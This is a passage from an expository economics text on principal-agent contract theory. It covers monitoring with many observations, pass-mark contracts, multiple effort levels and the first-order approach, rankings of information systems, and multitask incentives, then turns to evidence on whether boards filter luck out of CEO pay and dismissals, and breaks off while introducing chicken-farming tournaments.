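A principal with a lot of data may lose almost nothing by paying only two different wages. Frick, Iijima and Ishii (2023), in *Monitoring with Rich Data*, study a worker who chooses his effort once, after which the principal sees n independent observations. For example, a quality control system might scan the same widget many times, or n students might each review a course. As n grows, the principal's cost approaches what she would pay if she could see his effort. They ask how fast this happens under different kinds of contract.

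With the best contract, the gap shrinks exponentially. For two effort levels, it shrinks roughly in proportion to e^(−Dn), where

D = Σ f_L ln(f_L/f_H)

As the number of observations n grows, the principal's loss from not observing effort directly shrinks exponentially under the best possible contract. The rate is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how different two distributions are. Here it is the average log-likelihood ratio of an observation, slacking relative to working, if the worker slacks. Frick and colleagues prove that the best two-wage contract has the same exponential rate. For large n, the principal would therefore gain more from even 1% more data than from replacing the two wages with the best possible schedule.

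The rate depends on where she sets the pass mark. Let a be a slacker's chance of passing and b a hard worker's. To make working worthwhile, the utilities from passing and failing must differ by c/(b − a), so the variance of a hard worker's utility is

b(1 − b)c²/(b − a)²

With plenty of data, b − a is close to 1 for any sensible pass mark, so reducing a, the chance that a slacker passes, any further helps little. The variance then depends mostly on 1 − b, the chance that a hard worker fails. The principal should therefore make the test as lenient as she can while still deterring slacking, with a pass mark only slightly above what a slacker achieves on average.

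Frick and colleagues work through a case in which each observation is normally distributed like output in the earlier examples, around 1 for a hard worker and 0 for a slacker. The worker has exponential utility, 1 − e^(−0.1w), high effort costs him 0.8 units of utility, and his outside utility is 0. If effort were visible, he would accept a wage of 16.09. The table gives the expected pay under two-wage contracts with two different pass marks for the average observation, and under the best linear contract:

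| Number of observations | Pass mark 0.1 | Pass mark 0.5 | Linear pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 18.30 | 35.59 | 19.33 |
| 9 | 16.25 | 18.42 | 17.53 |
| 25 | 16.09 | 16.25 | 16.61 |

With nine observations and a pass mark of 0.5, a hard worker fails 7% of the time and a slacker passes equally often. With a pass mark of 0.1, a slacker passes 38% of the time, but a hard worker fails only about once in 290 tries. The contract with the lower mark is much cheaper, but it needs a fine of about 4 for failure. A minimum on pay that ruled out such a fine would change the figures.

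Linear pay does badly here because its gap shrinks only in proportion to 1/n. Under a linear contract, the worker's pay varies with every small fluctuation in his average, even when the data leave no real doubt that he worked hard. Linear pay beats the lenient contract only with three or fewer observations.

D also ranks sources of data. Earlier, the principal had to know the worker's utility function to rank commendations against complaints. D is 0.116 for commendations and 0.087 for complaints, so with enough months of data on a single choice of effort, commendations are better for every risk-averse worker. Frick and colleagues show that their ranking agrees with Kim's criterion wherever Kim's applies and also covers the pairs that Kim's leaves unranked.

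As evidence of leniency, they cite Kissan Joseph and Manohar Kalwani's 1998 survey of firms with bonus contracts. The most common answer was that between 75% and 100% of workers received the bonus. That fits a lenient pass mark better than it fits the two examples above, where a hard worker gets the bonus 33% and 16% of the time. But the other two models can also produce higher shares if the numbers are different, and firms may hand out bonuses generously to avoid arguments.

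The case for two wages is weaker if the worker can see his results as they come in. The salesperson in an earlier section stopped trying once he had met his target, and a lenient pass mark would let him stop sooner. In Frick and colleagues' model, the worker can change his effort, but only rarely compared with the number of observations. Holmström and Milgrom's argument for linear pay concerns a worker who can adjust his effort after every result.

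The exponential rate holds for any finite number of effort levels, with D as the smallest divergence between the effort the principal wants and any less costly alternative. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025), on paying people to label training data for language models, finds that this rate disappears when effort is continuous. With two wages and n inspected samples, the gap then shrinks in proportion to 1/√(n log n), which is even slower than 1/n. This happens because a worker can then cut his effort slightly with almost no risk of failing a very lenient test, so the principal has to set a stricter mark and accept that some hard workers will fail it.

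## More than two effort levels and more than one task

So far the worker has had only one alternative to working hard. Suppose the call-centre worker can also rush, which means cutting callers short, so that he handles many calls but annoys some customers. Rushing costs him 0.5 units of utility, half as much as working properly. Each record then has two z-values, one against slacking and one against rushing:

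| Record | Works hard | Slacks | Rushes | z against slacking | z against rushing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.5 | −0.25 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.5 | 0.67 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.30 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| D | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.10 | −2.5 | 0 |

The best contract for two effort levels pays 21.05 for A or B, 11.64 for C and 1.12 for D. It fails here because the worker gets a higher expected utility, after subtracting the disutility of effort, from rushing (3.38) than from working hard (3).

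The principal needs one incentive constraint for each alternative. If z_j is the z-value against alternative j, and hard work costs the agent c_j more than that alternative, the constraints are

E_H[u(w)·z_j] ≥ c_j for every j

Grossman and Hart (1983), in *An Analysis of the Principal-Agent Problem*, showed that finding the cheapest contract is still a convex problem if the agent's utility is separable, since each further alternative only adds a linear constraint on utilities. With a multiplier μ_j for each constraint, the wage rule becomes

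1/u′(w) = λ + Σ μ_j z_j

The averaging argument still shows that two records should earn the same pay if all their z-values match. A and B now differ in how strongly they speak against rushing, so the principal may want to pay them differently. The best wages depend on how much effort rushing takes:

| Cost of rushing | Pay for A | Pay for B | Pay for C | Pay for D | Average pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
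| 0.9 | 21.05 | 21.05 | 11.64 | 1.12 | 17.18 |
| 0.7 | 18.50 | 26.54 | 9.01 | 1.77 | 17.35 |
| 0.5 | 15.90 | 33.30 | 6.52 | 2.66 | 17.92 |

If the disutility of rushing is more than about 0.88, the worker has no incentive to rush even under the old contract. The multiplier on rushing is then zero, so rushing drops out of the wage rule. As the disutility falls below that level, pay for A falls and pay for B rises.

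The weighted sum in the wage rule is still proportional to a single z-value, which compares the hard worker with an imaginary worker who picks among the alternatives at random, with probabilities proportional to their multipliers. When the disutility of rushing is 0.5, the imaginary worker slacks a third of the time and rushes two thirds of the time. He produces record A about 40% of the time, just as a hard worker does, so A is neutral evidence and earns almost exactly the neutral wage of 16. When the disutility of rushing is 0.7, he slacks slightly more often than he rushes, and A is evidence of hard work again. The principal cannot calculate this z-value from the data alone, because the weights depend on the worker's preferences.

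Distinctions that were useless with two effort levels can also become valuable when there are more. If rushing has an effort cost of 0.5, merging A and B would raise average pay from 17.92 to 19.96.

### Continuous effort and the score

A worker who can choose any amount of effort has infinitely many alternatives. Economists usually deal with this by considering only alternatives very close to the effort the principal wants. Suppose output is normally distributed with standard deviation 1 around the worker's effort, the principal wants an effort of 1, and output turns out to be 3. The z-value against an effort of 0 is 0.92. Against an effort of 0.9 it is only 0.185, because the two efforts are hard to tell apart, but dividing by the 0.1 difference in effort gives 1.85 per unit. Against 0.99 it is 1.985 per unit. As the alternative gets closer to 1, the z-value per unit of effort approaches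 2, which is called the score.

In general, the score is f_a/f, where f is the density of the data at the effort the principal wants and f_a is the rate at which that density changes with effort. It is also the derivative of the logarithm of the density, which statisticians use to find the most likely value of an unknown parameter. Holmström showed in 1979 that the wage rule for continuous effort is

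1/u′(w) = λ + μ f_a/f

The data again reduce to one number, the score, which can exceed 1. In the normal example, the score is output minus 1, so an output of 10 has a score of 9, whereas its z-value against an effort of 0 is just below 1. The cap on rewards in the two-effort model therefore need not apply when the principal only has to deter small reductions in effort.

### When small changes are not the problem

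The rule for continuous effort relies on the first-order approach. As Mirrlees warned, this approach can fail, because an agent who cannot gain from a small change in effort may still gain from a large one.

For example, suppose a researcher chooses an effort e between 0 and 1, at a cost of e units of utility, and finds a new drug with probability 3e² − 2e³. This probability rises slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again. The principal wants an effort of 0.7, where the probability is 0.784 and rises at a rate of 1.26 per unit of effort. The first-order approach gives a bonus worth 1/1.26, or 0.79 units of utility. With this bonus, the researcher cannot gain from working slightly more or less. But his expected utility is 0.784 × 0.79 − 0.7, or about −0.08, and he can get 0 by doing nothing.

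A bigger bonus does not solve the problem, because the agent would then choose either no effort or effort above 0.7. The lowest positive effort that any bonus can induce is 0.75, with a bonus of 0.89.

William Rogerson and Ian Jewitt found conditions that rule out such cases, and Kirkegaard (2017), in *A unifying approach to incentive compatibility in moral hazard problems*, explains both sets of conditions with one argument. He compares the real problem with an imaginary one in which probabilities and effort costs always change at the rate they do at the effort the principal wants. If small changes from that effort do not benefit the agent in the real problem, his expected utility in the imaginary one is the same at every effort level. It is then enough to check that no effort level gives him higher expected utility in the real problem than in the imaginary one.

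Rogerson's condition is that the probability of output falling short of any given level declines at a diminishing rate as effort rises. At every other effort level, the real chance of falling short is then at least as high as the imaginary one. If pay rises with output, the agent does no better in reality than in the imaginary case, so he cannot gain by changing his effort. The drug researcher's case violates the condition because his first units of effort have increasing returns.

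Jewitt uses a weaker condition on the probabilities but a stricter one on the contract. As effort rises, only the running total of the probabilities of falling short of each output level, added up from the lowest, has to decline at a diminishing rate. However, the agent's utility from pay must rise with output at a diminishing rate. Kirkegaard compares this tradeoff to the two standard ways of ranking gambles. Everyone who likes money agrees on how to rank some gambles, and people who also dislike risk agree on how to rank more of them.

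If output is effort plus luck, Rogerson's condition requires that larger amounts of luck are never less likely than smaller ones, which rules out the normal distribution. Jewitt's condition on the probabilities holds for any distribution of luck, and his condition on utility holds for normal luck if the agent's relative risk aversion is at least 1/2. However, without a limit on pay, normal luck leads to the extreme punishments that Mirrlees described. A pay floor makes utility flat over low outputs and then rising, which violates his condition on utility.

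Holmström assumed in 1979 that the agent's best effort was unique, and he wrote that this was very difficult to validate except in specific problems. An approach that is valid when the principal sees only output may fail when she sees other signals too. Kirkegaard gives conditions under which it remains valid as she adds independent signals. He also finds that a new signal can move the effort that is best for her to induce further from the effort she would choose if she could observe it. This can happen because the signal reduces the cost of inducing every effort level, but may reduce it much more for some levels than for others.

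### Signals about the wrong temptation

Under Holmström's theorem for continuous effort, a signal has value if it changes the score, which compares the desired effort only with the effort levels closest to it. Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb (2019) show in *The informativeness principle without the first-order approach* that a signal that changes the score can still be worthless if the agent is more tempted by a distant effort level.

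Suppose the call-centre worker can work hard, leave early, or spend the day at his desk running his own business. The last option is the slacking in the original example and costs him nothing. Leaving early costs him 0.5 and produces records A to D with probabilities 0.22, 0.165, 0.29 and 0.325, which are nearly as bad as those from slacking. Under the original contract he gets 3 from either working hard or running his business, and 2.6 from leaving early.

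The principal could add the log of the agent's hours to the contract. The log is complete in 90% of months if the agent works hard or runs his own business from his desk, and in 50% of months if he leaves early. It is therefore strong evidence of whether he left early. After record A, the z-value against leaving early is 0.69 if the log is complete and −1.75 if it is not. But adding the log to the contract has no value, because the agent is not tempted to leave early and the log does not distinguish hard work from running his own business. Chaigneau and colleagues have in mind a similar case, in which a manager spends long hours at the office on a pet project.

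They therefore define a stronger property, global informativeness. A signal is globally informative if, for every alternative effort, it changes the likelihood ratio between that alternative and the desired effort at some output level. Such a signal always has value if exactly one alternative tempts the agent.

An informative signal sometimes should not affect pay when the agent has several tempting alternatives to working hard. In one example, an agent who works hard produces high or low output with equal probability, and a signal takes one of two values with equal probability. Working hard has an effort cost of 1, and each of his two alternatives has an effort cost of 0. After high output, one signal value has a z-value of 0.5 against the first alternative and 0 against the second, and the other signal value has the reverse. The alternatives are equally tempting, so their multipliers are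 equal and the weighted sum of z-values is the same for both signal values. The signal therefore should not affect pay, even though it is globally informative.

The exception depends on an exact tie. Suppose the agent has square-root utility and needs an average utility of 6 from pay. With the tie, average pay is 52 with or without the signal. If one alternative has an effort cost of 0.1 instead of zero, average pay is still 52 without the signal but falls to 50.52 with it. Chaigneau and colleagues prove that such ties are the only exceptions, apart from cases where a flat wage already gets the effort the principal wants. If parameters were drawn at random, the chance of a tie would be zero. They also prove that no property weaker than global informativeness guarantees that a signal has value, because any signal that lacks global informativeness is worthless for some range of probabilities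 and effort costs.

*Moral Hazard Severity and Contract Design*, an article in the RAND Journal of Economics, studies an agent who must be paid both to develop a new project and to announce honestly when he has done so. Whether a signal belongs in his contract depends on how severe the control problem is, as well as on whether the signal is informative.

The same analysis gives one justification for models with only two effort levels. Chaigneau and colleagues show that if higher output is always stronger evidence of higher effort, and effort has increasing returns throughout, the agent's only tempting alternative is zero effort. Pay then needs to depend only on the z-value against zero effort, even though effort is continuous. But increasing returns at every effort level are as unlikely as Rogerson's diminishing returns throughout, so the principal generally can't know in advance which alternatives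 will tempt the agent.

### Ranking information without the first-order approach

In 1979 Holmström believed that Blackwell's ranking was the only general way to compare signals. With two effort levels, that ranking is the same as ranking signals by the spread of their z-values, but with more levels it is stricter than a principal needs.

*Ranking Statistical Experiments via the Linear Convex Order and the Lorenz Zonoid* (Chen, 2025) proposes a weaker ranking, the linear-Blackwell order. One system ranks above another if, for every set of weights, the weighted sum of its z-values is a mean-preserving spread of the other system's sum with the same weights. This extends Kim's criterion to many alternatives. The earlier proof that spread lowers the cost of incentives still works, with λ + Σ μ_j z_j in place of λ + μz.

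Chen proves the converse when pay has an upper and a lower limit. If one system gets effort at least as cheaply as another, whatever the parties' attitudes to risk and the agent's disutility of effort, it must rank above the other in this order. The proof does not need the first-order approach.

An adaptation of one of his examples shows how the ranking differs from Blackwell's. An inspector can write one of two kinds of report on a worker who may work hard, slack or rush. A "spot check" has a 50% chance of revealing what the worker did and is otherwise blank. An "exclusion" always names one thing the worker did not do, chosen at random from the two possibilities. The principal cannot produce an exclusion by adding noise to a spot check, because she would have to turn blank reports into statements such as "he did not rush", and some of these would be false, whereas an exclusion is always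 true.

She can nevertheless give the worker the same incentives with spot checks. Suppose with exclusions she gives him one unit of utility unless the report shows that he did not work hard. He always gets it if he works hard, and gets it half the time if he chooses another effort level. With spot checks she can give him one unit if the report is blank or shows hard work, and his expected utilities are the same. Chen shows that spot checks can match the expected utilities of every contract based on exclusions, so they rank higher as long as they are blank no more than half the time.

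Xia arrives at the same ranking by geometry. He separates the true outcome of the work from the report on which the contract depends. Each payment schedule gives the agent a certain expected utility for each true outcome, and the agent's choice of effort depends on nothing else. A better report lets the principal choose from a larger set of these profiles. The size of the set depends on which payments she may use, so Xia gets three rankings:

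| Utilities from pay that the principal may use | Name of the ranking | What the better report guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Any | Column space | She can get every effort that she could get with the other report |
| Zero or more | Conic span | Getting effort never costs more if the agent is risk neutral and pay has a floor of zero |
| Between zero and one | Zonotope | Getting effort never costs more, whatever the agent's attitude to risk |

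The zonotope ranking is Chen's order. A report that is better in the Blackwell order is also better in the zonotope ranking, and a report that is better in the zonotope ranking is also better in the other two. The yes-or-no report and the report with blanks in Xia's earlier example have the same column space, so the principal can induce any effort with either one. The report with blanks is better in the conic-span ranking, but neither is better in the zonotope ranking.

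The column-space ranking matters only with more than two effort levels. With two, any informative data is enough to induce high effort if pay is unlimited, but with three it may not be. Suppose the call centre learns only whether the month ended in record A. A hard worker produces A with probability 0.4, a slacker with 0.2 and a rusher with 0.5. A worker who slacked a third of the time and rushed two thirds of the time would also produce A with probability 0.4, but at an average effort cost of 0.33 instead of 1. So under any contract, either slacking or rushing is better for the worker than working hard.

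Xia shows that the new conic-span and zonotope rankings coincide with Blackwell's, and so add nothing to it, if no report in the better system is redundant. A report is redundant if its probabilities can be built up from those of the other reports. The spot check has four possible reports for three actions, so it contains redundancy. Like the averaging argument, the rankings also require the agent's attitude to risk to be independent of his effort.

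### When a good measure draws effort away

In the examples so far, the principal knows which effort she wants and looks for the cheapest way to get it. If the agent has several tasks, a good measure of one can also change which efforts are worth asking for.

Holmström and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, use the linear model of their earlier article, in which pay is a fixed sum plus a share of measured performance. They discuss proposals to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Tests measure basic skills, but they don't measure curiosity or creative thinking. Suppose a teacher spends effort t₁ on basic skills and t₂ on thinking skills, each unit of either is worth 1 to the school, and her cost of effort is

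½t₁² + ½t₂² + ½t₁t₂ − t₁ − t₂

The last two terms mean that she enjoys some teaching and does it even without a bonus. The term ½t₁t₂ means that effort on one task makes effort on the other more tiring. Suppose also that tests measure t₁ perfectly, so incentive pay involves no risk.

| Bonus per unit of tested skill | Effort on basic skills | Effort on thinking skills | Total value minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|
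| 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 2.00 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 0.33 | 2.17 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 0 | 2.00 |

With only one task, a perfect measure would justify a bonus of 1, the full value of the work. Here that bonus drives out the teaching of thinking skills, and the school does no better than with a fixed salary. The best bonus is 0.5. If k is the coefficient on t₁t₂, Holmström and Milgrom's formula gives a best bonus of

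(1 − k) / (1 + rσ²(1 − k²))

where r is the teacher's risk aversion and σ² is the variance of the test results. The noise in the tests and the competition between tasks are separate reasons for a weak incentive. If teaching one skill makes it easier to teach the other, k is negative and the school should pay more than it would for basic skills alone. If the two tasks compete completely, k is 1 and the best bonus is zero, however precise the tests are.

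Holmström and Milgrom prove the extreme case for a home contractor. The owner can measure whether he finishes on time but not his courtesy or attention to detail. The contractor cares only about his total effort, and up to some point he doesn't mind working. Under a fixed price he is willing to divide that effort as the owner wishes. Any reward for speed makes him put all his effort into speed, and the job is worth nothing without some attention to detail, so the best contract is a fixed price, even if he is risk neutral.

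This is consistent with the informativeness principle, which applies when a flat payment fails to get the effort the principal wants. Here the owner settles for the effort a fixed price can get, because she cannot pay for more without losing quality. No incentive constraint restricts her at that effort, so no signal has value, even though the completion date is evidence of what the contractor did.

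Holmström and Milgrom use the same model to explain why firms pay their own staff differently from outsiders. Fast-food franchisees keep at least 90% of their sales, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically get no explicit incentive pay. A franchisee also owns the restaurant's long-term value, so strong rewards for current sales do not make him neglect it, as they would a manager who does not own it. Firms can also protect an unmeasured task by restricting alternatives to it, such as personal business during working hours, or by giving easily measured and hard-to-measure tasks to different employees.

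The linear model assumes that the quality of the measures does not depend on the agent's effort. Kirkegaard drops this assumption in an equally simple model and finds that several of the linear model's predictions no longer hold.

George Baker studied a related problem in 1992, in which the performance measure rewards the wrong things. Holmström gives a simple version in his lecture. The principal values only the main task, but the agent can raise measured performance equally well by manipulation. Suppose each activity costs the agent half the square of his effort on it. If he gets a share s of measured performance, he puts effort s into each activity, so the principal and agent together gain s from the main task and lose s² in effort costs. Their net gain is largest when the share is one half. A share of 1 would leave no gain, because the cost of manipulation would equal the net value of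 the useful work.

The measure shows the agent's total effort without noise, but it doesn't show how much of that effort is useful work and how much is manipulation. If the agent shifts effort from one to the other, every result remains as likely as before, so the z-value against that shift is zero for all results and no payment based on the measure can deter it.

Holmström's example of such manipulation is the bank Wells Fargo. Its branch managers earned bonuses for selling more products to existing customers, and when the targets rose, some of them opened accounts without the customers' knowledge. These accounts brought in about $2.6 million, but the bank paid $185 million in penalties, and thousands of employees were dismissed or resigned.

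### Contracts when the alternatives are unknown

A principal who doesn't know all the actions the agent could take cannot calculate the z-values, but she can look for the contract that guarantees her the best result. If she knows some of those actions and pay cannot be negative, that contract is linear, as Carroll showed in 2015.

Suppose both parties are risk neutral and the principal knows of one project, which costs the agent 4 and produces 32 or nothing with equal probability, or 16 on average. If she gives him half of the output, he can get 8 − 4 = 4 from this project. He may have other options she doesn't know about, but he will choose one only if it gives him at least 4 after costs. His average pay must then be at least 4, and since she keeps the other half of the output, she also gets at least 4 on average.

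If the project were his only alternative to doing nothing, she could get him to do it for much less. Paying him 8 when output is 32 would, on average, just cover his cost and leave her with 12. But he would then gain nothing from the project, so he might prefer some effortless activity that hardly ever produced anything, and her guaranteed profit would be zero. In general, the share of output that gives her the best guarantee is the square root of the ratio of the project's cost to its average output, which here is the square root of 4/16, or one half.

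The shape of the contract matters as well. If she pays 16 for any output of at least 20, the known project earns the agent as much as under the half share. But he might have a free option that produces exactly 20 a quarter of the time. It would also give him 4, leaving her with 20/4 − 4 = 1. A half share prevents this because his pay can rise only if hers does.

In Carroll's contract, the money value of output is essential even though the principal is risk neutral, because it ties the agent's gain to hers. According to Holmström, Leonid Hurwicz and Leonard Shapiro gave a similar justification in 1978 for the equal split common in sharecropping. He calls Carroll's version especially elegant, though not yet as tractable as the linear model he developed with Milgrom.

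## Evidence from executive pay, farms and experiments

Researchers who study real contracts are in much the same position as Carroll's principal. They can estimate f_H from company records but not f_L, so they cannot calculate the z-values, and without z-values almost any pay scheme fits the wage rule. If a firm pays more for medium output than for high output, an economist can always explain this by assuming that medium output is better evidence of effort.

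Most tests concentrate on luck that researchers can measure and the executive cannot influence, because this lets them test the principle without knowing any likelihood ratio. Suppose an oil company's profit is p = a + δo + u, where a is the chief executive's contribution, o is the price of oil and u is luck that nobody can measure. By the informativeness principle, the executive's pay should take the oil price into account even though he cannot influence it. In Holmström and Milgrom's linear model, pay should depend on p − δo, which is profit minus the part that came from the oil price.

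### Do boards filter out luck?

Early evidence suggested that they do. Gibbons and Murphy (1990), in *Relative Performance Evaluation for Chief Executive Officers*, used data on 1,668 chief executives of 1,049 corporations from 1974 to 1986. Raises and the chance of keeping the job both increased with the company's own performance and decreased with the performance of its industry and of the stock market. If two companies each returned 15% to shareholders, one when the market rose 20% and the other when it rose 5%, the second company's chief executive could expect the larger raise. Gibbons and Murphy also found that boards seemed to compare executives with the whole market more than with their own industry. That is odd if the aim is to remove luck, since companies in the same industry usually share more of it.

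These results show that boards filter out some luck, but not how much. Bertrand and Mullainathan (2001), in *Are CEOs Rewarded for Luck?*, measured how much luck still affects pay. They used a source of luck to predict each company's performance, then estimated how strongly pay responded to the predicted part. If boards filtered out luck completely, pay would not respond to that part.

They began with large American oil companies between 1977 and 1994, when the price of oil swung widely for reasons such as Saudi Arabia's decision to raise production at the end of 1985. They then turned to 792 large corporations from 1984 to 1991 and used two other sources of luck. One was the exchange rates that matter most for competition from imports in each industry, and the other was the average performance of the rest of the industry. The table gives the percentage increase in the executive's total pay:

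| Source of luck | Return on assets up 1 point, any cause | Return on assets up 1 point, luck | Shareholder wealth up 1%, any cause | Shareholder wealth up 1%, luck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oil price | 0.82 | 2.15 | 0.38 | 0.35 |
| Exchange rates | 2.36 | 4.39 | 0.31 | 0.57 |
| Industry average | 2.07 | 4.00 | 0.25 | 0.29 |

(For oil companies, the accounting measure was a slightly different rate of return.) Executives gained at least about as much from lucky results as from results in general. The luck estimates are imprecise, and the one for oil and accounting returns is compatible with anything from about 0.1 to 4.2. We therefore cannot tell from the data whether boards reward luck more than skill. But in every case except the last figure in the bottom row, Bertrand and Mullainathan can reject the hypothesis that boards filter out luck completely.

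Stock options can't explain the result. Most options gain value whenever the share price rises, whatever the reason, so they reward luck automatically. But Bertrand and Mullainathan left out changes in the value of options that executives already held, and they found a similar response in salary and bonus alone, which a board can adjust every year.

Average pay at the oil companies also showed signs of responding asymmetrically to the oil price. The two moved in the same direction in 12 of 17 years, and in the other five, pay rose while the price fell.

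### Dismissals after bad luck

Chief executives can also lose their jobs because of bad luck. Jenter and Kanaan (2015), in *CEO turnover and relative performance evaluation*, collected 3,365 changes of chief executive from 1993 to 2009 and classified 875 of them as forced. Boards were significantly more likely to dismiss executives after their industry had done badly, and somewhat more likely after the whole market had. A fall in industry performance from the 90th to the 10th percentile doubled the probability of dismissal.

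Earlier researchers, using samples from the 1970s and 1980s, found that boards ignored industry and market shocks. Jenter and Kanaan attribute their different result to a larger, more recent sample and a better method, so it is hard to know whether boards changed or earlier tests missed the effect.

Dismissing an executive in a downturn may be justified. A slump may call for different skills, or a weak executive may do more visible damage in hard times, which makes bad results stronger evidence against him. If boards were simply blaming executives for the slump, investors might react less favourably to those dismissals. In an online appendix, Jenter and Kanaan found no difference between share-price reactions to dismissals in industry recessions and in booms. Investors therefore showed no sign of thinking the extra dismissals in recessions were worse than the others, though this is weak evidence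 that those dismissals were justified.

### What companies say they do

Since December 2006, American companies have had to disclose the terms of their executives' pay, so researchers no longer have to infer from pay alone whether companies compare executives with peers. De Angelis and Grinstein (2019), in *Relative Performance Evaluation in CEO Compensation*, read the 2007 disclosures of 494 companies in the S&P 500. Ninety percent granted performance-based awards, and 34% of those companies tied some of the award to performance relative to peers. On average, they tied about half of the award's value to the comparison, or about a sixth across all companies with performance awards.

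The typical contract ranks companies and ignores how far apart they are. Of the companies that compared executives with peers, 88% used the company's rank and only 14% used its distance from the peer average (a few used both). Pay started at a threshold rank, rose with rank and stopped rising at a cap. For example, an executive might earn nothing below the 10th percentile and nothing extra above the 90th. The most common measurement period was three years.

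Even these awards leave some luck in pay. More than half of the companies that used peer comparison used it only in equity awards. Suppose a median rank earns an executive 10,000 shares. If a boom lifts every company's share price from 50 to 60, his rank stays the same, but his award is worth 600,000 instead of 500,000.

Boards' choice of peers also only loosely matches what filtering predicts. About a third of the peers were outside the company's broad industry. Of the ten companies whose share prices moved most closely with a company's own, only about a quarter were on its list of performance peers. A board that wanted to remove as much shared luck as possible would have chosen more of those ten.

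Companies also keep a list of peers for setting executive pay, and De Angelis and Grinstein treat the companies on it as competitors for the same executives. In the median company, about 96% of the performance peers were on the pay list too. De Angelis and Grinstein think this overlap shows that companies also use peer comparison to keep talented executives from leaving.

### Explanations for the missing filter

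Bertrand and Mullainathan favored the explanation that many executives control their own boards and are restrained mainly by the fear that shareholders will notice outrageous pay. Shareholders look less closely when profits are high, whatever the cause, so these executives' pay rises with luck as readily as with skill. If so, companies with better oversight should pay less for luck.

Companies with large shareholders on the board generally paid less for luck. Each additional director with at least 5% of the shares reduced pay for luck by a third when performance was measured by accounting returns, and by 23% when it was measured by shareholder wealth, though the second estimate was not statistically significant. Pay for performance in general did not clearly fall in either case. An executive nine years into the job got about 35% more for lucky accounting returns than a new one if the board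 had no large shareholder, but pay for luck did not increase with time in the job if it had one. Bertrand and Mullainathan (2000), in *Do CEOs Set Their Own Pay?*, had also found that well-governed companies charged executives for their options, while poorly governed ones charged them little.

The evidence on governance compares different companies, and Bertrand and Mullainathan warn that it doesn't prove that adding a large shareholder would change how a given company pays its executives. Executives' control over their boards also cannot easily explain dismissals. An executive who controlled his board would have it excuse him for an industry slump, but Jenter and Kanaan found that boards are more likely to dismiss CEOs after one.

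Outside job offers could explain pay for luck without any failure of governance. If an oil boom makes oil executives more valuable to other companies, U in the participation constraint rises, and the board has to pay more to keep its executive. Pay then follows the oil price even though the price is not evidence of effort. Bertrand and Mullainathan looked for signs of this and found no significant link between an industry's returns and how often its companies changed chief executives. For accounting returns, industries with the most turnover had the least pay for luck, the opposite of what competition for executives should produce. They concede that the threat of leaving might matter even if few executives leave. But outside offers also don't easily explain why oil companies tended to raise pay in years when the oil price fell.

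De Angelis and Grinstein argue that outside offers can instead be a reason to compare executives with peers. If an executive beats his peers, other companies learn that he is talented and bid for him. A contract that rewards relative performance promises in advance to match those bids. Peer comparison should therefore be rarer where executives can't easily move. Using 38,177 annual pay records from 1992 to 2017, they found that it was rarer for:

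- founders, executives near retirement and executives with specialised experience
- industries that usually promote insiders
- states that enforce agreements not to join a competitor

An earlier study by Shivaram Rajgopal, Terry Shevlin and Valentina Zamora reached the opposite conclusion. They found that companies that had done well used less peer comparison afterwards, and they took good past performance as a sign that an executive could easily move. De Angelis and Grinstein think past performance measures an executive's talent relative to others. Their own five measures are closer to an executive's ability to leave. They acknowledge that their results do not rule out filtering, since a contract can serve both purposes.

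An executive whose pay rises with the stock market could sell index futures to cancel that part of his risk, so the board would gain little by removing it for him. This might explain why companies leave market movements in pay. It works less well for industry profits, which are harder to trade, and for dismissal, which an executive can't insure against. He may also be able to reduce his exposure through the company's own risk management. Bertrand and Mullainathan cite Peter Tufano's study of gold-mining firms, in which managers' holdings of shares and options helped to predict how the firms managed risk.

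Rivalry gives companies a reason to avoid judging executives against competitors. Suppose two rivals each earn a profit of 10, and one could start a price war that would reduce its own profit to 9 and the other's to 5. An executive paid for the difference between the profits would start it, because he gains 4 on that measure while his shareholders lose 1, but an executive paid for his own company's profit would not. Gibbons and Murphy list such sabotage among the drawbacks of peer comparison, along with collusion and seeking out weak colleagues. The risk of sabotage could explain why they found that executives were compared more strongly with the market than with their industry, since no executive can do much harm to the whole market.

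Bloomfield, Bourveau and colleagues (2024), in *Executive Incentives and Strategic Talent Acquisition*, used resumes to trace employees who changed companies. Companies that paid their chief executives for beating named peers hired significantly more staff away from those peers than from other rivals in the industry. The difference was greatest for highly skilled and long-serving employees, who are the hardest to replace. Bloomfield and colleagues conclude that the companies were trying to damage their peers' results. A more innocent explanation is that companies choose as peers the firms most like themselves, which also employ the people they most want to hire.

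Rivalry can't explain why executives gain from movements in the oil price or exchange rates, because removing the effects of these movements from pay would give nobody a reason to harm a competitor. Bertrand and Mullainathan chose to study these movements partly for this reason.

For oil companies, however, Holmström has a different objection, mentioned earlier, that complete filtering would distort investment. Suppose a well would cost $50 million to drill and produce a million barrels, and oil sells for $60 a barrel. The well is worth drilling, but if the executive's bonus values oil at a fixed $40 a barrel to protect him from price swings, drilling would reduce his bonus. The problem is less severe if the board instead subtracts an amount that depends on the oil price but not on what he decides to drill, because he would still gain from the well. But if he sold some oil fields, the subtraction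 would no longer match the company's exposure to the oil price, so a risk-averse executive might keep fields that he should sell.

Bertrand and Mullainathan considered a related argument, that executives should have an incentive to forecast the oil price or respond to it. They agreed that a board should reward an executive who saw a boom coming when others did not. But their test measured how pay changed at the average company, so an executive who did what every other oil executive did still got the reward. Their reply answers the forecasting argument better than it answers Holmström's, because a company may want all its executives to drill more when the price is high, including those who do no better than average.

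Finally, boards may find luck hard to measure. To filter out the oil price, a board needs to know δ, and may have only a few years of data to estimate it. Bertrand and Mullainathan reply that some companies do filter, so it must be possible. Of the explanations for pay, weak boards fit their evidence best, but no single explanation fits both pay and dismissals.

### Chicken farmers

Peer comparison is much more direct in American chicken farming. A processing company supplies chicks and feed to farmers, who raise the birds in their own sheds. When the company collects a flock, it works out the cost of chicks and feed per pound of chicken and compares this with the average for other flocks collected at about the same time. A farmer whose cost is below the average earns more per pound.

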